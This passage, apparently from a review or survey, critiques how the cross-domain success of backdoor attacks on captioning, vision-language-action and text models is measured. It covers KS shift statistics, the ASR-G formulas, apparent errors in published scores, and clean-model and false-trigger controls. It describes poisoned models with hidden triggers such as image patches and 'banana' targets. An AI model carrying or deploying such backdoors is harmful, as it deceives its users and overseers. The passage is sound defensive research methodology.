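Whatever the method, a tester needs some measure of how far the new data are from the old. Liang and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares two lists of numbers. For any threshold *t*, let $F_1(t)$ be the share of the first list that is at or below *t*, and $F_2(t)$ the same share for the second list. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any threshold:

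$$D=\max_t\,|F_1(t)-F_2(t)|$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose five original examples have scores of 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, and five restyled ones have scores of 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.21. The table shows the gap at some possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Original scores at or below it | Restyled scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
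| 0.13 | 0% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.18 | 40% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.21 | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |
| 0.24 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

No other threshold gives a larger gap than 0.15 does, so the KS statistic is 0.6.

The number also measures how well the score alone can tell the two sets apart. If someone draws an example from either set with equal chances, a guesser who sees only its score can guess "restyled" for scores of 0.15 or less and "original" for higher ones. This rule is right for 60% of the restyled examples and all the original ones, so it is right 80% of the time on average. When the shifted scores tend to be lower, as here, the best single threshold is right with probability $(1+D)/2$.

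Liang and colleagues scored each example using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when a text fits a picture. Each score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the example's image and text. They then calculated a KS statistic between the distribution of scores in the original set and the distribution in each of the six shifted sets.

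### Nearly equal scores for the two image sets

The six published values are 0.604, 0.597, 0.392, 0.384, 0.276 and 0.137. Liang and colleagues write that the shift is largest for images, moderate for questions and smallest for answers. If so, the two image sets score 0.604 and 0.597. The order of the values in the figure might instead give the image sets 0.384 and 0.392, but this would contradict the text. Either way, the two image scores differ by less than 0.01.

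In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues report that Realism had the largest KS value, followed by Expressionism. If that order still holds, Realism's value is 0.604 and Expressionism's is 0.597. By the guessing rule, someone who saw only the similarity scores could recognise a Realism example 80.2% of the time and an Expressionism example 79.9% of the time, so the two shifts are practically the same size by this measure.

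LowFrequency's success rate on COCO was 1.00% after Realism and 51.48% after Expressionism. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to Realism's "greater distributional mismatch", but a difference of 0.007 in the KS statistic is very weak support for that. The BadNets patch also did slightly better after Realism, which we wouldn't expect if larger shifts simply did more damage. Realism may still be further from the original photographs in some respect that affects certain triggers, but the KS analysis doesn't show it.

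The KS statistic can miss a difference between two sets because it reduces each example to a single number, the fit between a picture and its text. A set of well-captioned holiday photographs and a set of equally well-captioned X-rays could have similar distributions of fit, and so a KS statistic close to 0. A cold, muted version of a picture of sheep still matches a caption about sheep, so the change of palette may hardly affect the score. LowFrequency, however, hides its trigger in gradual variations of brightness and colour, so the same change could plausibly interfere with the trigger. This is a guess, but it would explain a large difference in ASR between two sets with similar KS values.

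A high KS value can also come from damage to the examples. If Stable Diffusion removes a dog from a picture but the caption still mentions the dog, the similarity falls, and the wrong caption registers as a domain shift. Liang and colleagues take the large values for images as evidence of realistic variation between domains, but those values may partly reflect captions that no longer fit.

The values for text are even harder to interpret. Changing only the question can't change the similarity between image and answer. The KS values for the question sets are well above 0, so the text in the calculation must have included the question, at least for those sets. Generic questions contain almost no information about a particular picture, and CLIP was trained on captions, so it isn't obvious what the similarity between such a question and an image measures. The standard CLIP text encoder also accepts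 at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 60 words of English. If the longer answers really gained 100 words each, CLIP would have left out much of the added text unless Liang and colleagues split it up.

### Embedding distances and domain classifiers

A more direct measure of the shift in images would leave the text out. A vision encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and the tester compares the embeddings of the two sets. With restyled data, the tester can compare each photograph $x_i$ with its own restyled version $x_i'$ and average the results over all *n* pairs:

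$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\cos(e(x_i),e(x_i'))\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of a picture. The distance *d* is 0 if the encoder can't distinguish the two versions, and it grows as they move apart. Wrong captions have no effect on it, although missing objects still do. COCO and Flickr30K have no such pairs. For them, a tester can use the Fréchet distance, which compares the average embedding and the spread of the embeddings in each set:

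$$d_F^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The averages are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the embeddings vary around them. "Tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The result depends on the encoder. OpenFlamingo uses the CLIP vision encoder ViT-L/14, which would be a sensible choice for measuring the shift because the rest of the model receives only its output from a picture. If the two styles were equally far from the originals in that encoder's space, it would be hard to attribute a difference in ASR to the overall size of the shift. The direction of the shift could still matter, since a change of colour may affect a trigger even if a change of outline does not.

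The tester can also train a small model, called a domain classifier, to tell original pictures from shifted ones, and then test it on new pictures from both sets. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier could not tell the sets apart, and an accuracy near 100% means they are easy to separate. The KS statistic in effect describes a very crude classifier of this kind, which uses only a single similarity score. A classifier given the whole picture could also use colour, texture and outline.

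The classifier would probably do too well on restyled images. Stable Diffusion leaves traces that a classifier can learn, so accuracy might reach almost 100% for both styles, and the tester couldn't tell which is the larger shift. The control set of lightly processed photographs would be useful here too. If the classifier has to separate the restyled images from that set, it can rely less on the generator's traces and has to rely more on style.

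Classifiers restricted to one kind of feature could then show how the sets differ. One might use only the average colours of a picture, another only its outlines, and a third only its fine texture. If the colour classifier separated Realism from the originals much more easily than it separated Expressionism from them, the conjecture about LowFrequency would have some support. For text, a tester could do the same with word counts and vocabulary, which would also show whether the shortened or the lengthened answers are closer to the originals.

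## ASR-G and other scores for loss of attack success

A cross-domain test gives at least two success rates, the reference ASR from matched data and the ASR after the change of domain. Liang and colleagues combine them into one number, ASR-G, an "attack-normalized generalization metric". Normalising makes sense because attacks start with different success rates. InputAware reached only 53.20% on COCO before any restyling, so it could lose at most 53.20 percentage points, while the BadNets patch started at 99.52% and could lose nearly twice as much. Dividing by the starting value shows what share of its original success each attack keeps.

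### The two published formulas

Let *b* be the reference ASR, from a model tuned on the original data, and let *a* be the ASR of a model tuned on shifted data. Both models face the same test photographs, so *a* is $A_{so}$ and *b* is $A_{oo}$ in the notation for the four combinations of training and test data. In the 2024 version of the study, Liang and colleagues define the score as

$$g=\frac{a-b}{\max(a,b)}$$

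This score runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if the shift makes no difference, negative if the attack gets weaker and positive if it gets stronger. The 2025 version adds 1 and caps the result:

$$G=\min\left[1+\frac{a-b}{\max(a,b)},\ 1\right]$$

The capped score runs from 0 to 1 and is simpler than it looks. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the larger of the two is *b*, and the expression inside the brackets becomes

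$$1+\frac{a-b}{b}=\frac{b+a-b}{b}=\frac{a}{b}$$

This is below 1, so the cap has no effect. If *a* is equal to *b* or larger, the fraction is zero or positive, the sum is at least 1, and the cap brings it down to exactly 1. The whole formula therefore reduces to

$$G=\begin{cases}a/b & \text{if } a<b\\ 1 & \text{if } a\ge b\end{cases}$$

The one exception is an attack that never succeeds in either test. Then both formulas divide zero by zero and have no value.

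For the BadNets patch on COCO with expressionist training images, the 2025 formula gives 7.68 / 99.52 = 0.08, which is the published score. The 2024 formula gives (7.68 − 99.52) / 99.52 = −0.92.

### The meaning of *a* and *b*

The 2025 paper describes the formula with the attacker's dataset first and the user's second. A reader who took this order literally would set *a* to the success rate on the attacker's data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 99.52% of the attacker's pictures but only 7.68% of the user's. The formula then gives 1 + 91.84 / 99.52 = 1.92, which the cap reduces to 1, a perfect score for an attack that mostly fails on the user's data. Under this reading, an attack that succeeded more often on the user's data than on the attacker's would score less than 1.

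The published score of 0.08 for BadNets rules out this reading, and the paper's notation also supports the other one. Liang and colleagues write the success rate of the matched experiment, with LADD for training and COCO for testing, using the symbol that stands for the user's dataset in the formula, so that symbol must mean the reference ASR. The subscripts seem to indicate the distribution of the training data, although the wording suggests that they indicate the test data.

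The mistake is easy to miss in code because the program still runs and returns plausible numbers between 0 and 1. A tester can catch it by entering figures from a known collapse, such as those for BadNets, and checking that the score is close to 0.

### Published scores that don't fit

Two sets of published scores don't match the success rates printed beside them. LowFrequency's ASR on COCO fell from 90.52% to 51.48% when the training images were expressionist, so its score should be 51.48 / 90.52 = 0.57. The published score is 0.73, which is the result of dividing by WaNet's reference ASR of 70.22% instead. On Flickr30K, the score should be 59.20 / 94.60 = 0.63, but the paper again gives 0.73, which matches division by WaNet's reference ASR of 81.30%. Liang and colleagues probably used the wrong row of their reference table.

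The error was already in the 2024 version, where the corresponding score on COCO is −0.27 instead of −0.43. Elsewhere in that version, the same substitution turns a loss of 0.11 into a gain of 0.13. With the correct references, LowFrequency's mean ASR-G for the expressionist set is 0.60 instead of 0.73, and on COCO the attack scores slightly below InputAware's 0.61.

The other case is StyleBkd with Shakespearean questions. In the supplement, Liang and colleagues report an ASR of 13.44% and an ASR-G of 0.01 on Flickr30K after training on lengthened questions. After training on shortened questions, the ASR is 23.52% and the ASR-G is 0.93. Both scores should have the same reference, and 0.93 implies a reference of about 25%. An ASR-G of 0.01 with an ASR of 13.44% would require a reference of about 1,344%.

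The reference ASR cannot exceed 100%, so ASR-G can never be lower than the cross-domain ASR written as a fraction. StyleBkd's ASR-G must therefore be at least 0.13, and with a reference ASR of 25% it would be about 0.53. Liang and colleagues cite the score of 0.01 as a sign that StyleBkd is markedly sensitive to the wording of questions. StyleBkd probably lost about half of its success in the cross-domain test, which is a large loss, but the backdoor still fires on roughly one input in seven.

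### Ratio, difference and the success rate itself

A ratio measures how much of an attack's success survives, not how dangerous the attack still is. The table compares two hypothetical attacks with four real ones. The real figures are for COCO after training on expressionist images, and the scores for LowFrequency use its own reference ASR.

| Attack | Reference ASR (*b*) | ASR after the shift (*a*) | Difference in points | 2024 score | ASR-G |
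|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack (invented) | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong attack (invented) | 100% | 60% | −40 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| BadNets | 99.52% | 7.68% | −91.84 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| LowFrequency | 90.52% | 51.48% | −39.04 | −0.43 | 0.57 |
| InputAware | 53.20% | 32.70% | −20.50 | −0.39 | 0.61 |
| DualKey | 76.72% | 97.36% | +20.64 | +0.21 | 1.00 |

The weak attack has a perfect ASR-G but works on only 100 of every 1,000 triggered inputs, while the strong attack has an ASR-G of 0.60 and works on 600. The model with the strong attack is therefore the more urgent one to take out of service, even though its ASR-G is lower.

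Real attacks can also have a higher ASR-G despite succeeding less often. On Flickr30K, StyleBkd had an attack success rate of 23.52% and an ASR-G of 0.93. DualKey, after training on the Realism set, succeeded about twice as often on the same photographs (48.60%) but had an ASR-G of 0.56.

The plain difference has the opposite weakness. An attack that falls from 10% to zero loses only 10 points even though it no longer works, while one that falls from 100% to 60% loses 40 points and still works most of the time. The measures disagree on LowFrequency and InputAware. LowFrequency lost almost twice as many points, but the two kept nearly the same share of their original success, and LowFrequency ended with the higher ASR.

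If the reference ASR is close to 100%, the choice between ratio and difference hardly matters, because *a*/*b* is then close to 1 minus the loss. For example, a fall from 99% to 89% is a loss of 10 points and a ratio of 0.90. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, use the difference, as Feng and colleagues do in the Trigger Generalization Gap. Zhong and colleagues' trigger is a contradiction between the question and the picture, such as a question about a red object when the object in the picture is white. They trained models on GQA, a collection of questions about images, and tested them on another, VQAv2. They report the ASR after the transfer and its change from the matched test. The transferred ASR was nearly 99%, so a ratio would have given readers much the same information.

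*MTAttack* (2025) gives a model several triggers with different target outputs, and compares this attack with five competing methods by cross-dataset ASR rather than by a ratio. For the owner of a poisoned model, cross-dataset ASR is the most useful single figure because it estimates how often the backdoor would work on inputs like those in the test. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. An attack could score highest because it transfers well or because it was already stronger before the shift, and the reference ASRs are needed to distinguish the two.

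None of these measures shows whether the backdoor works on the same pictures before and after the shift. An ASR-G of 0.60 doesn't necessarily mean that the attack still succeeds on 60% of the pictures where it used to succeed. Suppose the reference model gives the target output on pictures 1 to 500 of a 1,000-picture test set, and the model trained on shifted data gives it on pictures 501 to 800. The success rates are 50% and 30%, so the ASR-G is 0.60, but there is no picture on which the attack succeeds against both models. To find the overlap, the tester has to save the result for every picture. A small overlap would suggest that the second model responds to the trigger in different scenes from the first, which might help to explain why an attack fails.

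### Several domains at once

When an attack is tested on more than one target domain, a tester can report the lowest success rate among them, often called the worst-domain result. This is a reasonable measure of reliability for an attacker who can't predict what the user's data will look like. DualKey's four results with restyled training images (two styles, each tested on COCO and Flickr30K) average 70.70%, but the lowest is 39.94%.

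The highest result matters more to a defender, because a backdoor that works in one domain can do harm there even if it fails everywhere else. LowFrequency's ASR in the same four tests ranged from 0.10% to 59.20%, so reporting only the minimum would make the attack look harmless. Both extremes also depend on how many domains the tester tried, because adding a domain can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but never do the reverse. The minimum from a study with two domains is therefore not comparable with the minimum from a study with twenty.

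Another option is to count how often ASR exceeds a threshold. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) does this for a backdoor with many possible triggers. Its "trigger-level ASR" is the share of triggers whose ASR over a set of images exceeds a chosen level. A tester could count domains in the same way and report, for example, that an attack's ASR stays above 50% in two out of four domains.

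The result can depend heavily on the threshold. At 50%, LowFrequency and DualKey each pass two of their four tests. At 45%, DualKey passes three, because its 48.60% result now counts. At 60%, LowFrequency passes none. The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results, preferably basing it on something practical, such as the success rate at which an attack would be worth the effort to an attacker.

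*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* uses a second threshold within the ordinary ASR. An attack on an image succeeds if the similarity between the model's caption and the target description exceeds a set value. This suits long target descriptions, which a model will rarely reproduce word for word. After a change of domain, however, a model tuned on long answers may express the target description in more words. If this lowers the similarity, the ASR can fall even though the caption still contains what the attacker wanted. Searching captions for a target word such as "banana" mostly avoids this problem.

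The safest choice is to publish every success rate. For the six image attacks, two test collections and three training sets (original, Expressionism and Realism), that is 36 numbers, which fit in one table. Readers can then calculate whichever ratio, difference or minimum they need and find errors like the one with LowFrequency. The main text of the 2025 paper has a table of the success rates after restyling, but it shows the reference rates mainly in graphs. The 2024 version has the exact values.

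### Gains above the reference

DualKey's ASR on COCO was 76.72% after training on the original images and 97.36% after training on the expressionist ones. Its ASR-G under the 2025 formula is 1.00, the same as if its ASR had not changed. The 2024 formula gives +0.21, so the switch to the 2025 formula lost the information that the attack had become stronger.

Three attacks with rewritten answers all have an ASR-G of 1.00, although their ASRs exceeded the reference by very different amounts. After training on the lengthened answers, InputAware's ASR on Flickr30K was 78.81%, against a reference of 48.40%, a gain of 30.41 points. WaNet's was 97.23%, against 81.30%, a gain of 15.93 points, and LowFrequency's was 95.19%, against 94.60%, a gain of 0.59 points. InputAware's gain is surely the most important of these results for a defender, because a test on matched data would have badly underestimated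 the attack.

The cap makes some sense because Liang and colleagues wanted to measure survival, and an attack can't survive more than completely. A scale from 0 to 1 is also easier to read than one on which a rise from 40% to 80% counts as +0.50 and a rise from 1% to 10% counts as +0.90. But a gain may also be a sign of a problem with the reference. If an attack does much better on data that should make it harder, the reference model may have learned the backdoor poorly by chance, and then every score with that reference in the denominator is too high.

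The cap also biases averages downward. Suppose an attack's ASR starts at a reference value of 80% in each of two domains, then rises to 100% in one and falls to 60% in the other. The average ASR is unchanged, and the plain ratios, 1.25 and 0.75, average 1. The average ASR-G is 0.875, because the cap removes the gain but keeps the loss. With the cap, random variation between training runs would lower the average score below 1 even if the shift had no effect, because about half the runs would probably fall slightly below the reference.

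### Small references and misleading averages

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If the cross-domain ASR is 1% and the reference is 2%, the score is 0.50, but an error of one percentage point in the reference would change the score to 1.00 or 0.33. With a reference of 90%, the same error would change a score of 0.50 by less than 0.01.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, several of the attacks had hardly any effect even on matched data, so an ASR-G would be almost meaningless. In a test of 1,000 pictures with a reference of zero, a single caption with the word "banana" after the shift would give a score of 1.00, or +1 under the 2024 formula, even if the caption was correct because the picture contained a banana. Liang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a poisoning rate of 5% in their restyling experiments, where the lowest reference for an image attack is InputAware's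 48.40%. The ratio is less reliable for StyleBkd, which has a reference of about 25%. A tester who wants to use the ratio could set a minimum reference in advance, perhaps 20%, and give only the two success rates for attacks below it.

Small references also have too much influence on an average of ratios. Suppose an attack falls from 100% to 20% in one setting and stays at 2% in another. The ratios are 0.20 and 1.00, with an average of 0.60. If the tester averages the success rates first, the result is 11% after the shift and 51% before it, a ratio of 0.22. For settings *i* with ratios $r_i=a_i/b_i$, the two calculations are

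$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i}=\frac{\sum_i b_i r_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The average of ratios gives every setting the same weight, including those where the attack hardly worked in the first place. The ratio of averages weights each setting by its reference ASR, so those settings have little effect on the result. The two methods agree if the reference ASRs are equal, and give close results if they are similar. For InputAware with expressionist images, the reference ASRs are 53.20% on COCO and 48.40% on Flickr30K, and the two methods give 0.39 and 0.40.

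Liang and colleagues use an average of ratios to compare their own attack, MABA, with BadNets on three models and two styles, which gives six scores per attack. They report means of 0.318 for BadNets and 0.682 for MABA, but these means include only the first five scores. They omit the score for BLIP-2 in the last column, which is 0.01 for BadNets and 0.26 for MABA. Including it lowers the means to 0.267 and 0.612. The omission makes both attacks look more durable than they should, but it doesn't change the conclusion, because MABA's advantage shrinks only slightly, from 0.364 to 0.345.

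MABA did much better than BadNets on OpenFlamingo and Otter but much worse in one of the two tests on BLIP-2. In that test, which used the other style, BadNets scored 0.94 and MABA 0.21. MABA is therefore better on average only for this selection of models.

The abstract gives the difference of 0.364 as a 36.4% increase in the "attack success rate of generalization". This is a difference between two averages of ratios, not a rise of 36.4 percentage points in ASR. A draft of the revised paper by Liang and colleagues gives the same change, from 0.318 to 0.682, as an improvement of 114.5% relative to the BadNets score. Neither percentage measures how many more captions would mention a banana.

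### Setting the loss against clean performance

A change of domain can make a model worse at everything. If training on restyled images leaves it unable to describe photographs, a fall in ASR may have little to do with the backdoor. Liang and colleagues address this informally by observing that restyling harms the attacks more than it harms performance on clean samples. One could turn this comparison into a score by dividing the share of ASR that remains by the share of clean performance that remains.

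With expressionist training images, the BadNets model's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 89.07 to 82.98. The model kept 93% of its clean score but only 8% of its ASR, while the Blended model kept 93% and 99%. The change of domain therefore reduced BadNets' attack success far more than it reduced caption quality, but reduced Blended's slightly less. ASR-G alone doesn't show how either attack's loss compares with the loss in caption quality.

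But 93% of a CIDEr score isn't comparable with 93% of an ASR, because OpenFlamingo already scored about 74 CIDEr before tuning, whereas the backdoor started with an ASR near zero. The clean gain from tuning fell from about 15 points to about 9, so the BadNets model kept roughly 60% of it. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the model learned both the extra captioning skill and the backdoor from the same training examples. The backdoor's 8% is still far below 60%, but the captioning skill looks much less robust than it did at 93%.

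The division would also barely change the ranking of the attacks. All six models kept between 92% and 97% of their CIDEr scores on COCO after training on expressionist images, so dividing by these shares would change the scores by similar proportions. In a study where clean performance varied more, the division would give an attack that ruined the model's captions a higher score than one that left them intact.

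Multiplying avoids this. *BadVLA* (2025) attacks vision-language-action models, which control robots on the basis of images and instructions. The aim of the attack is to make the robot fail when the trigger is present, and the paper's definition of ASR includes clean performance:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{SR_w}{\widehat{SR}_w}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)$$

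*SR* is the share of tasks that the robot completes, with the trigger (*w*) or without it (*w/o*), and hats mark the values for an untampered baseline model. The left factor is large if the trigger causes many failures, and the right factor is close to 1 if the robot works normally without the trigger. A robot that always fails rightly scores 0, since its owner wouldn't keep using it.

However, very different attacks can get the same score. Suppose the baseline completes 80% of its tasks with or without the trigger. One poisoned model completes 8% with the trigger and 60% without it, so its score is 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675. Another completes 26% with the trigger and 80% without it, so its score is 0.675 × 1 = 0.675. The first model's owner would probably notice the drop to 60%, but the second model would pass every ordinary check.

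*AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark that includes the BadVLA attack, measures clean performance separately and defines the success rate of an attack that makes the robot fail as 1 − *SR*. Separate measures make it easy to see which kind of damage an attack does, but this success rate also counts ordinary failures. If an untampered robot completes 80% of its tasks and doesn't react to the trigger, the attack has an ASR of 20%, whereas the BadVLA formula gives 0. The ASRs that the two papers report for the same attack are therefore not comparable.

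Separate figures are also better for captioning models. A table of each model's ASR and CIDEr score before and after the shift shows whether the backdoor weakened, whether the model as a whole got worse, and whether an owner would be likely to notice.

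## Controls, sampling error and a worked calculation

ASR includes every triggered input on which the model gives the target output, even if it would have done so anyway. The background rate is how often the target output appears for reasons other than the backdoor. If a change of domain raises the background rate, ASR rises with it, and a backdoor that has stopped working can seem to have partly survived.

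Even without a backdoor, a model may produce the target output more often in a new domain because that domain contains more of the target. For example, a caption of a market stall may mention bananas because there are bananas on the stall. A model also makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and some of those mistakes may match the target output. In a classifier with two classes, every mistake on an input from the non-target class counts as a success for the attacker. The trigger may also look like the target, in which case an untampered model could respond to it too.

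### Genuine bananas

Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the word "banana" appears in the caption, so a caption that correctly describes a real banana also counts. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, four failed attacks still scored about 0.7% on COCO, against almost 0% on Flickr30K. A likely reason is that some COCO photographs show real bananas, but this is an inference because the results tables contain no test without the trigger.

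WaNet's results on COCO support the inference. Liang and colleagues report an ASR of 0.74% at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and 0.70% at 1%. If the model had begun to learn the backdoor, a tenfold increase in poisoned examples should have raised the ASR, but it would not change the number of real bananas in the test set.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two collections. The published rates are multiples of 0.02% on COCO and nearly always of 0.1% on Flickr30K, which suggests test sets of 5,000 and 1,000 pictures. WaNet's 0.74% on COCO would then be 37 captions out of 5,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.0%. Its score on Flickr30K was zero out of 1,000, which would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 0.4%.

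InputAware doesn't fit, because at the same poisoning rate of 0.1% it scored 0.12% on COCO, or about 6 captions, although its test photographs presumably contained the same bananas. Perhaps its pattern made the fruit harder to recognise. Captions of the same photographs without the pattern would show whether it did.

Subtracting a 0.7% background from both BadNets success rates on COCO only lowers the ratio for expressionist training images from 0.08 to 0.07. But WaNet's ASR after the same shift is 0.84%, about what bananas alone would produce, so its ASR-G of 0.01 is no evidence that any of the backdoor survived.

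### The untampered model and the attack success rate difference

One control is to give the triggered inputs to a model that never saw a poisoned example. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, turned this control into a score, the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

$$\mathrm{ASRD}=|\mathrm{ASR}(f_p,T_p)-\mathrm{ASR}(f_c,T_p)|$$

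Here $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ is a clean model with the same architecture, and $T_p$ is the set of triggered test inputs. Both models receive the same inputs, so any difference must come from their training.

Shen and colleagues applied the score to text classifiers. The table gives their results for BERT, a standard language model, on the film-review sentences of SST-2.

| Trigger | ASR, poisoned model | ASR, clean model | ASRD in points |
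|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word (BadNets) | 100% | 8.92% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | 98.18% | 25.46% | 72.72 |
| Biblical style | 94.70% | 79.98% | 14.72 |

The three success rates are within 6 points of one another, but the differences range from about 15 to 91 points. Most of the "success" of the biblical style has nothing to do with poisoning. On a set of hate-speech posts rewritten as poetry, the clean model reached 88.55% and the poisoned one 90.04%, a difference of 1.49 points. (Shen and colleagues' appendix repeats one style's differences for all four styles, so it is safer to calculate them from the two success rates.)

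Shen and colleagues suggest that rewriting a sentence can make it so unlike the training data that the classifier gets it wrong, or can change its meaning so that the target label becomes correct. A detector that measured how improbable each text was flagged 21.1% of the poetic SST-2 sentences as out of distribution. The clean model gave the target label to 79.45% of the poetic sentences, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation unless the detector missed many cases. Shen and colleagues searched by hand for sentences whose meaning had changed and show a few, but they don't estimate how common these are.

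Both causes are a concern in a cross-domain test, because restyling pictures or rewording questions can have the same effects without any trigger. The clean model must therefore go through the same domain shift as the poisoned one. If the attacker's data are expressionist pictures, the right comparison is a model tuned on the same pictures without the poisoned examples, because a clean model tuned on photographs might make different mistakes.

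ASRD has two weaknesses. First, the absolute value hides the direction of the difference, so a poisoned model that gives the target output 20 points less often than the clean one scores the same as one that gives it 20 points more often. A signed difference avoids this. Second, a high clean-model rate limits the score. With the clean model at 88.55%, even a model that had learned the trigger perfectly would have an ASRD of only 11.45 points on those posts. A small ASRD may therefore mean that the backdoor is weak or that the clean model already gives the target output on most of the test inputs.

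Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) make the same subtraction for models that read program code. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* reports an ASR of 70.7% for one trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. This is only 14.0 points above an unpoisoned model, which must therefore have scored 56.7%. Choosing the poisoned examples at random raised the ASR by 3.9 points, to about 60.6%, and without the control a reader would conclude that this backdoor works more than half the time.

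The control would be especially useful for two of the attacks on captioning models. Liang and colleagues optimised DualKey's image patch towards the description "This is a yellow banana", and they built MABA's trigger from yellow ellipses. An untampered model might well produce captions that mention bananas when either trigger is present. There is some indirect evidence against this for DualKey, since the model with a poisoning rate of 0.1% was nearly clean and scored only 0.76% on COCO with the trigger present. That result doesn't cover models tuned on restyled pictures, for which DualKey's scores were erratic.

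### The poisoned model without the trigger

A tester can also run the poisoned model on inputs from the same domain without the trigger. This reveals inputs where the target output is correct, as well as ordinary mistakes. Unlike a test on a clean model, it can also show whether poisoning has made the model give the target output too often even without the trigger, for example by mentioning bananas whenever a picture looks a little odd.

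*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) includes untriggered queries as a control for language models that use software tools. Each configuration was tested on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 untriggered ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 94% throughout, and the backdoor fired on between 0.1% and 1.2% of the untriggered queries. The larger number of untriggered queries makes sense because this second rate is so low. A rate of 0.1% is five queries in 5,000 but only one in 1,000, where one query more or less would double the estimate or reduce it to zero. The untriggered queries came from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection, so the rate might differ for users who ask mainly about law or medicine. In a cross-domain test, the untriggered queries should therefore come from the target domain.

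### Inputs that already merit the target output

A tester can remove some of the causes of the background instead of estimating it. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) does this by defining ASR only over test inputs whose correct label is not the target, much like Kurita and colleagues' label flip rate. In a captioning test, the tester could leave out every picture that has a banana in its COCO object labels or in any of its human captions.

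The filter doesn't remove inputs that the model mistakes for the target even without the trigger. If the model mistakes a yellow canoe for a banana, the picture stays in the test and counts as a successful attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) avoids this by counting attacks only on inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly without the trigger. On its own, this rule would keep inputs whose correct label is the target, so a tester needs both filters.

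Leaving out inputs that the model already got wrong can distort a comparison between domains. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% after a shift, the filter keeps 900 of 1,000 inputs in one domain and 500 in the other, and the 500 are probably the easier ones. The two success rates are then measured on different kinds of input. The filter is also hard to apply to captions, which are rarely just right or wrong. One workable approach is to keep every picture whose untriggered caption doesn't mention a banana, and report how many pictures remain in each domain.

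### Incomplete triggers and the false triggered rate

A backdoored model may also respond to text that only resembles the trigger. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this on film reviews. Their trigger was a whole sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend, and it had an ASR of 95.97%. Ordinary reviewers often write sentences that contain only part of this trigger. The ASR was 94.41% for "I have watched this movie with my friends", 92.65% for "I have watched this movie last weekend", and 39.59% for a version that mentioned only the nearby cinema.

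For a false trigger *S*, Yang and colleagues define the false triggered rate (FTR) as

$$\mathrm{FTR}(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+S)=y_T,\ y\neq y_T\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y\neq y_T\}\big]}$$

The FTR of *S* is the share of inputs with a non-target label *y* on which the model gives the target label $y_T$ when *S* is present. The FTR of a whole trigger is the average over parts of it that people might plausibly write. In practice, five parts were averaged. Each part was inserted into all the non-target test reviews, because too few reviews contained it naturally and comparing different reviews would be unfair. The average FTR of sentence triggers ranged from 55.23% on Amazon reviews to 99.23% on Jigsaw, a set of toxic comments.

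The false triggers also still worked after a change of data. When Yang and colleagues poisoned a model with Yelp reviews and then trained it on clean IMDb reviews, the full trigger sentence had an ASR of 96.01% on IMDb, and the average FTR was 71.67%. A study that reported only the ASR would show that the backdoor had survived, but not that false triggers often activated it too.

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the score, under the name "false trigger rate", to evaluate attacks on large language models. For Llama2-7B-Chat and a set of Twitter posts, the BadNets attack had an ASR of 99.00% and a false trigger rate of 10.50%, while the CBA attack had an ASR of 100% and a false trigger rate of 99.00%. The ASRs are nearly the same, but the model attacked with CBA responds to a wrong trigger almost as often as to the right one.

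The 10.50% may not involve the backdoor at all. The BadNets model classified 92% of ordinary posts correctly, so mistakes alone could account for most of it. Yang and colleagues' clean model got 6.54% of ordinary reviews wrong and gave the target label to a similar share, between 5.77% and 6.90%, of those with one of the sentences added. An FTR therefore needs a clean-model control as much as an ASR does.

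For image triggers, a tester could paste in a plain grey square, half of the noise patch or a patch with different noise. The grey square shows whether covering part of the picture is enough to change the caption. With DualKey, the tester should try the patch and the special words separately. The tester should run all of these tests in both domains, since a model might distinguish the real patch from a grey square on photographs but not on expressionist pictures.

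### A worked calculation

The following numbers are invented. A tester evaluates a poisoned model on original and shifted pictures, with and without the trigger, using 1,000 independent pictures in each of the four conditions.

| | Original domain | Shifted domain |
|---|---|---|
| Target output with the trigger | 950 (95.0%) | 400 (40.0%) |
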